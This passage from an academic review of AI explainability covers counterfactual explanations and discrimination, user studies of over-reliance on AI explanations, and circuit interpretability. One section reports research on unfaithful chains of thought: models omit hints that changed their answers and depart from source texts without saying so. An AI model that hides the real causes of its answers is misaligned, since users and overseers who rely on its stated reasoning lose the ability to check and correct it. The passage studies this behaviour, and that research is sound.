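Designers also need a better test of explanations than user satisfaction. Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, argue that a good explanation *should* convince a rational person, and that people's trust should match the quality of the system. An explanation that makes users trust every output equally fails this test, however much they like it. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) similarly proposes judging explanations by whether they help people probe a system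 and repair problems, which is close to what Hoffman and colleagues want.

*Black Box Deployed* (2025) raises a different objection, that demanding human-like explanations from language models assumes that they reason as people do. This is a good objection to explanations that cite a system's beliefs and desires without evidence that it has any, but it is weaker against causal and counterfactual explanations. "You would have got the loan with $30,000 in savings" is true or false however the system works internally. Premise 5 is therefore easier to defend as a claim about the form of explanations than about what they should cite.

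### Causes that a short explanation leaves out

A true explanation can hide the cause that matters most. Suppose the lender in the loan example instead requires a score of 225,000 from one ethnic group and 215,000 from everyone else. An applicant from the first group scores 220,000, and the lender tells them that another $1,000 in savings would have been enough. This explanation is true, contrastive, causal and short, but it leaves out that the lender would have approved the same application from someone outside that group.

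Something like this happened with the law students. The network predicted lower grades for black students. For one black student, the counterfactual explanation specified an exam score of 33.5 and being white. For a white student with a below-average prediction, it specified only an exam score of 34.9, although the same network made both predictions. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race is irrelevant.

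Advice about what to do is even more likely to hide discrimination. Methods that recommend actions normally exclude changes to race because people can't act on them. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which makes it less likely that an important cause goes unmentioned. But this helps reveal discrimination only if at least one counterfactual is allowed to change race, so a lender may need to explain separately why it refused an applicant and what the applicant can do.

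### Experts and auditors

Developers and regulators often need more than an everyday explanation. A regulator wants to know how a system treats thousands of people, and a developer may need the long chain of causes that would overwhelm a customer. Miller replies, in part, that the original survey was about everyday explanations of particular decisions. The 2023 paper also allows for other methods in regulation and scientific discovery. This reply is reasonable, but it limits premise 5 to explanations for people who want to understand or use a particular output.

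Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias. At the lender with two thresholds, an auditor could look at everyone who scored at least 215,000 but less than 225,000. The auditor would find that the lender had refused all the applicants from one ethnic group and approved all the others, even if each applicant had received a true explanation that didn't mention ethnicity.

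## Experiments with people who receive AI explanations

Researchers can test the argument's conclusion about AI by giving people different kinds of explanation, or none, and seeing who does better. But "better" can mean several things:

- *Satisfaction*: how good people say the explanation is.
- *Trust*: how far they say they would rely on the system.
- *Prediction*: how often they can work out what the system will decide in a new case.
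- *Joint accuracy*: how often their own final decisions are right when they have the system's advice.
- *Retained skill*: how well they do afterwards without the system.

Joint accuracy can hide *over-reliance*, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even though they also accept more of its mistakes.

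### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual and causal explanations with no explanation. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit, based on units drunk, weight, time spent drinking, gender and whether the driver had eaten. For each of 40 drivers, participants predicted the app's decision and then saw the correct answer with a message. The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new drivers without feedback.

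| Message | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but not significantly better than the causal group. People in the counterfactual group were nevertheless much more satisfied than those in the causal group, and trusted the app more. The causal group predicted slightly better than the control group, but someone who collected only the ratings might have concluded that causal explanations were worse than no explanation.

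The counterfactuals also contained more information, because they gave a second number on the other side of the limit. Later experiments with a similar app made the two kinds of explanation more alike by using phrases such as "fewer units" and "many units". People still found the counterfactuals more helpful, but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either kind. When people had to decide whether they themselves would drive, counterfactuals worked better for cases under the limit and causal explanations worked better for cases over it. In both cases, the more useful explanation was the one that mentioned being over the limit.

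People's predictions of what a system will do can reflect what they already know about the subject, as well as how well they understand the system. When the app's decisions about drivers were always wrong, people's predictions matched them 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have relied on what they knew about alcohol instead of what they had seen the app do.

Explanations can also help people predict how language models will answer questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer.

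### Wrong answers become more convincing

People who use a language model usually want to know whether its answer is right, rather than to predict its next one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Lombrozo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 308 people, who answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer and didn't describe how a model had produced it.

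| What came with Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. When Theta gave no sources, people rated its justifications for wrong and right answers almost the same, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question also fell from about two-thirds to 28 per cent when Theta gave an explanation.

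Compared with a bare answer, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 when Theta was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any assistant that was right more than about 30 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, an explanation alone would beat sources alone only if the assistant was right more than about 75 per cent of the time. Even when explanations raise average accuracy, a few serious mistakes could matter more than that gain.

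Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed Theta less often on these three questions. But Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, so the questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

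Studies of earlier AI systems had found a similar effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw which words had most influenced the AI's answer were right 88 per cent of the time.

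Explanations didn't significantly improve on the confidence figure in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's wrong answers made people more accurate, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes by themselves. Miller's survey concluded that people find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than ones that cite probabilities. But in these tasks, a probability was just as useful as an explanation for deciding whether to follow the AI's advice.

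### Whether people can check

Some recent results are more encouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions, with a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, and adding its estimated probabilities made little difference. People given explanations written by a language model got 72.5 per cent right. They followed good advice more often, and when the model was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers.

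These results may differ from Kim and colleagues' because an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. Few people can do that with a claim about Brazil's population. But this can't fully explain the difference, because explanations made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes on the LSAT questions that Bansal and colleagues used. Experts wrote those explanations, including an argument for each wrong option, which may have made them unusually persuasive.

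A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) let people open two passages of evidence beside the model's verdict. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in this setting, and people often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. With Theta, people could also reach evidence through the links, but they opened them only about a quarter of the time. If the difference comes from how easy the evidence was to reach, designers should put the relevant passage next to the explanation instead of linking to a page that contains it.

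### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive explanations more directly. Its 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary, one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: its intensity, its benefits and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation mentions that many people would choose resistance training, and that pilates is better for flexibility.

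To find the foil, the researchers trained a second model on the choices of people who had no help. Participants did five cases alone, 14 with the AI and five more alone. The AI was right in about 71 per cent of cases.

In the last five cases, after adjusting for how well people had started, those who had read contrastive explanations were right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those who had read one-sided explanations and 32 per cent for those who had never had the AI. So contrastive explanations improved the skill people retained, but not joint accuracy, which was 56 per cent with contrastive explanations and 58 per cent with one-sided ones. Both groups followed 58 per cent of the AI's bad recommendations.

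The experiment's design may partly explain the lack of any effect on over-reliance. Whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was an even worse exercise, so the comparison made a bad recommendation look good. A foil better than the recommendation might have helped people reject it.

Another group made their own choice first, and the AI then explained why its recommendation was better. If explanations work best when they address the listener's real foil, this group should have learned the most. They scored 43 per cent, which was not significantly different from the groups given the predicted foil or one-sided explanations, and they felt less competent than either. However, when someone's choice matched the AI's recommendation, they got a one-sided explanation, so this group saw fewer contrasts. The group given a random foil scored 41 per cent, which was lower than the group given the predicted foil,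 but the difference was only marginally significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence for contrast in general than for matching it to the listener.

As with the alcohol app, people's impressions were a poor guide. How competent they felt had no correlation with how much they had learned.

### Arguments for and against

A system can also give arguments against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew some mathematics and science, but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group read the model's *reasoning trace*, the text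 it generates before answering, and another read a summary of the trace.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

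The reasoning trace and the two-sided arguments led to equally many correct judgments. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read the trace accepted more answers, whether right or wrong. Those who read the two-sided arguments accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, though, so the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 53 to 47 per cent, comes from about six judgments.

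Other evidence on explaining more than one answer is mixed. Bansal and colleagues showed some participants highlighted words for the AI's second choice as well as its first, but this did not improve the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. Buçinca and colleagues mention a fact-checking experiment in which reading why a claim might be true and why it might be false made people less likely to over-rely on a language model when it was wrong. Full arguments may work better than highlighted words because they give people a reason to change their minds.

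None of these experiments fully tests Miller's proposal to provide evidence instead of a recommendation, because participants always saw the AI's answer too. The early test by Le, Miller and colleagues comes closer, and it found that people made better decisions.

### From short tasks to everyday use

Most of these participants were crowd workers who spent less than half an hour on unfamiliar problems. A doctor who uses the same tool every day has more knowledge, more at stake and more time to learn where it fails. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experts may also over-rely on AI, but it is less clear whether experts would learn from contrastive explanations as the crowd workers did. The final test came straight after the training, so the crowd workers' gains may not last.

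The AI systems were also wrong unusually often, because researchers need plenty of mistakes to measure over-reliance. Someone whose assistant is wrong once in 50 answers has less reason to check each one, and may miss a larger share of its mistakes than Theta's users did. Newer models may give better arguments for their wrong answers than the ones Kim and colleagues used. They got those arguments in 2024 by asking a chatbot to explain why a wrong answer was right.

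Still, the main results agree well with findings from the psychology of explanation. Reading someone else's explanation seems to make people overconfident, much as coming up with their own does. Giving people arguments on both sides resembles the remedy for that overconfidence, which is to have them explain the opposite outcome too.

None of these experiments tested whether citing the abnormal cause helps the users of an AI system, so they don't address the part of premise 2 about normality. The alcohol app would be convenient for a first test. If a driver drank an ordinary amount and is unusually light, and both were needed to put her over the limit, one group could read an explanation that cites the drinks and another group one that cites her weight. The accuracy of their predictions for new drivers would show which explanation taught them more.

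## Explaining language models and judging the explanations they give

People who read a language model's explanation usually can't tell whether the reasons in it influenced the answer. Researchers can find out more by changing the input, the text the model writes before answering, or the network itself, and seeing whether the output changes. On Woodward's interventionist theory, these tests give them causal information about the model.

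### Swapping internal states

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. A description of every number would leave out no cause, but it would be far too long to help anyone. *Causal abstraction* looks for a much simpler causal model that responds to interventions in the same way as the network. For a network that has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c, the test could go like this:

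1. Propose a simple causal model. Perhaps the network first works out S = a + b and then adds c.
2. Match S to a part of the network, such as a few of the numbers in a middle layer.
3. Run the network on two inputs. For 1, 2 and 3, S should be 3 and the output 6. For 4, 5 and 6, S should be 9 and the output 15.
4. Run the first input again, but give the chosen part the state it had with the second input.
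5. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the chosen part carries only the first number, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it carries the final answer, the output will be 15. So an output of 12 is good evidence for the proposed model. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs, and the *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the network does what the proposed model predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used this method on Llama, a family of language models, and found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, where counting eventually returns to its starting point.

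Even in this small example, the test can't distinguish a part that holds the sum of 4 and 5 from one that carries the two numbers separately. Both would produce 12, and no other swap would reveal the difference, because the output depends only on the sum. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the general point that the score uses only the simple model's output and ignores its variables and how they are connected.

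The score is also an average, so an accuracy of 80 per cent might mean that an explanation is right for small numbers and wrong for large ones. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore sort the inputs into those on which an explanation holds and those on which it fails. *PLOT* (2026) points out that even a very high score supports the explanation only for the pairs tested.

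### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation of a network can pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possibility.

First they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 matches that passed the swap test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Then they started from the network instead, looking for *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.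 As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how this can happen in a very simple network. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If someone fixes either node at 0 and keeps the other, the output still equals X. So two circuits, one with A and one with B, each reproduce the behaviour perfectly while leaving out half of the mechanism. The same problem arises with the fire that either lightning or a match would have started.

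Further interventions can settle this case. When X is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the real network still outputs 1, because of B. The circuit that contains only A outputs 0, so it is wrong. Only the circuit with both nodes gives the right answer every time.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic difficulty with how researchers match variables to parts of a network. Researchers usually train a map that translates the network's internal states into the variables of the simple model. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. Intuitively, the internal states normally preserve all the information in the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the variables by itself.

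They confirmed this with Pythia, a set of small language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained networks. Those networks can't do the task, so the score reflected the map rather than anything the network had learned. Linear maps, which are much more limited, came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always.

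More recent studies have looked for the same problem in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can account for the same behaviour. How much this matters depends on whether the circuits do the same thing. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions, which are more like copies of one explanation than rival explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. This is more worrying because two careful analysts could give a regulator different accounts of the same model.

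The number of alternative explanations also seems to depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Some explanations that appear to compete may also explain different things, since *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of one task.

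### Choosing by explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations of networks by their explanatory virtues. Under their rubric, an explanation rates higher if it traces causes all the way from input to output, unifies many observations, and uses general laws and principles.

Some of these virtues are useful for reasons that have little to do with elegance. For example, an account that runs from input to output is easier to refute because it makes more predictions about interventions. Simplicity is less helpful. In the network with two copying nodes, the two simplest circuits are both wrong, so anyone who prefers the fewest parts will reject the right one. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra node should rule out a completely different account.

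They also consider whether there needs to be a single explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that does this well, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make identical predictions. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter. If they predict different results for a new intervention, carrying out that intervention is a better way to choose between them than comparing their virtues.

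### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Asking a model for its reasons is much easier than searching for circuits. To check the reasons it gives, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a note suggesting that the answer is B. If the model switches from C to B, the note was a cause of its answer. An explanation that only discusses the merits of B is then unfaithful, because it leaves out the note that changed the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also left out a cause of their choice if the position of the stockings really did influence them.

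Reasoning models produce long reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, which often leave out the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 revealed some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. In a study of 12 open-weight reasoning models, 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. These two figures come from counting keywords, so they may include cases where a model mentioned the hint only to dismiss it. Even so, people who see only the final answer seem to miss many acknowledgements of the hint.

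Models may also disclose some kinds of hint more often than others. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time in a set of 445 logic puzzles, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A test that used only harmful hints would have made the model look almost completely open about its reasoning.

Another method is to delete a step from the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, between 74 and 88 per cent were necessary on five of the six tasks. The study calls the unnecessary steps "decorative", which may be too harsh. Deciding whether a film review is positive takes no written reasoning. Also,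 a model that can reach its answer in two ways will keep it when one of them is blocked, so an unnecessary step may still describe something that contributed to the answer.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied cases in which models departed from a source text they were supposed to follow. GPT-4o's chain of thought typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure. Claude Sonnet's usually argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. The study considers Claude's pattern more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible. But Claude's reasoning is a better explanation than GPT-4o's because it at least gives the reader a possible cause to check.

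### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

A planted hint is a convenient test because the researchers know the cause in advance, but success with hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method for making models' explanations more faithful that gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

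They therefore built a system that looks for strange behaviour in real conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that contained a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the function's output range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names are a good contrastive explanation of the mistake, because the two prompts differ only in the names.

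Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools for reading a network's internal states could help another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict which edits would change the behaviour. None of them improved on reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. These tools only observe the network, so the result doesn't count against methods that swap or alter its states.

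Models can also learn to predict their own behaviour. After training on the results of such edits, they predicted much more accurately whether a new edit would change their behaviour, even with prompts from a different source. Training them to write free-form explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and more mixed results.

Models' explanations of themselves are still informative. They help people predict a model's answers to related questions, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they also help another model do so, for every model it evaluated. Models also benefited from information about themselves that an outside observer didn't have. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people often lack this advantage. These findings are compatible with the results on hints. A doctor's stated reasons might help a colleague predict most of her diagnoses, even if she never mentions the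 influence of whichever drug company visited her last.

### How well models find explanations

Models also have to explain things other than themselves, such as symptoms and crimes. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on this and tested 11 models: five from the Qwen family, three from the Llama family, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. In four of the tests, the models chose among explanations or answers they were given, and their scores could be compared with average human scores.

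| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART: what links two events in a short story | 87.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE: everyday causes and effects | 87.4% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| True Detective: long mystery stories | 39.7% | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR: murder mysteries | 68.0% | 60.8% | 92.1% |

People were ahead on all four, but newer models have overtaken some of these human scores. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and six models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94 per cent on ART and about 73 per cent on True Detective. It answered only 50 questions from each, so the comparison with people is rough, but the difference on True Detective is large. Neither study included a Claude model or any of OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

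The survey also found that producing hypotheses was harder than choosing among them. When GPT-5.4 was given a list of possible diagnoses for a patient, the right one was among its top three choices 98.7 per cent of the time. When it had to come up with three diagnoses itself, they included the right one 63 per cent of the time. The model was good at comparing explanations, but sometimes it started from a bad lot, a set that left out the right explanation. A doctor who only asked it to rank a list would not discover this weakness.

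How the evidence arrives may also matter. In one part of AbductionBench, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack from 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, given over several turns. They rarely changed their first answer, but the researchers had turned off or minimized the models' extended reasoning for this test, which may have made revision less likely.

### Abduction as a syllogism

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests abduction in a stricter form. A typical problem gives the rule that everything in the bag was white and the observation that these balls are white. The best hypothesis is that the balls were in the bag. The corresponding deduction starts from the same rule and the fact that the balls were in the bag, and concludes that they are white. The test included 216 problems of each type.

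The study tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, all now old. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4 got 42 per cent of the abductions right and 72 per cent of the deductions. With eight examples, Llama-3-70B did best on abduction, at 75 per cent, compared with 85 per cent on deduction. Like people, the models did worse when a rule contradicted common sense.

The low scores mostly come from problems where the right answer was that neither hypothesis was a good explanation. GPT-4 got none of these right without examples, but in all of them one of the wrong options followed logically from the premises. For example, if everything white was in the bag, it follows that these white balls were in the bag, though this doesn't explain why they are white. A model that picked this option had made a valid deduction instead of an abduction. The models also had to answer in at most ten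 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. This left them no room to reason in writing, so the results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

### Pleasing explanations and true ones

Some philosophers think that training gives models the wrong goal. Models first learn to continue text that people wrote, and then developers often train them further on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, the model will learn to be convincing. Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that this kind of training favours what Lipton calls lovely explanations over likely ones. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) add that models tend towards "over-abduction", offering an explanation even when a person would say that they need more information.

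Chacón Sartori supports the argument with experiments on two tasks, making compiled programs run better and tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. In the task where the model could observe little of what affected the result, its actions succeeded more often than its explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other task, where it could observe more, its explanations were right more often than its actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. This is good evidence that the coherence of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the model is right, but it doesn't show that training on people's preferences is the cause, because the experiments didn't compare models with different training.

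Developers now also train reasoning models partly on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct answers instead of answers people like. That reward usually depends on the answer alone, so the explanation can still be wrong. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for covering the evidence and reasoning from it to the explanation, as well as for being correct. The tendency to please therefore results from what developers choose to reward, which they can change.

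### Real or apparent abduction

Floridi and colleagues also argue that models don't perform abduction and only produce text that looks like it. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a real fire, whereas a model that receives the word "smoke" produces "fire" because the two words often occur together in its training text. They say that a model that does better than people on a reasoning test may have seen many similar problems, and is likely to fail when the format changes.

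Arthur (2026) takes the opposite view in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. 120 people and eight models chose the better of two explanations in questions from ART. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with the performers pretending that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. The models wrote more before answering the questions that took people longer, even after allowing for question length. The correlation was highest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.55. People and models also made similar mistakes. People got 82.5 per cent right on the questions DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong.

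Arthur argues that the models must be reasoning, because they would have got nearly everything right if they had simply memorised the answers. That rules out memorising these particular questions, but not the broader imitation that Floridi and colleagues describe. A model that had absorbed people's habits of explanation would also find the same stories difficult. When most people and most models reject the official answer to a question, that answer may be doubtful.

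The disagreement is partly about what "abduction" means. Peirce used the word for producing hypotheses worth checking. Models clearly do that, and Floridi and colleagues accept that they at least appear to. If abduction also requires understanding, for example, what a fire is, test scores can't show whether models do it.

The claim that models only predict words is a weaker argument than it seems, because it describes their training task and not how they perform it. Llama also learned to predict text, and researchers found a procedure for addition inside it. Nobody has yet found a comparable procedure for abduction. The survey by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues lists how models represent and compare rival hypotheses among the questions that remain largely unanswered. Researchers could use the swap test here too. They could look for a part of a network that seems to represent how well one hypothesis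 fits the evidence, replace its state with one from a case where the fit is poor, and see whether the model switches to the rival. If it did, they would still have to rule out other explanations of the switch.
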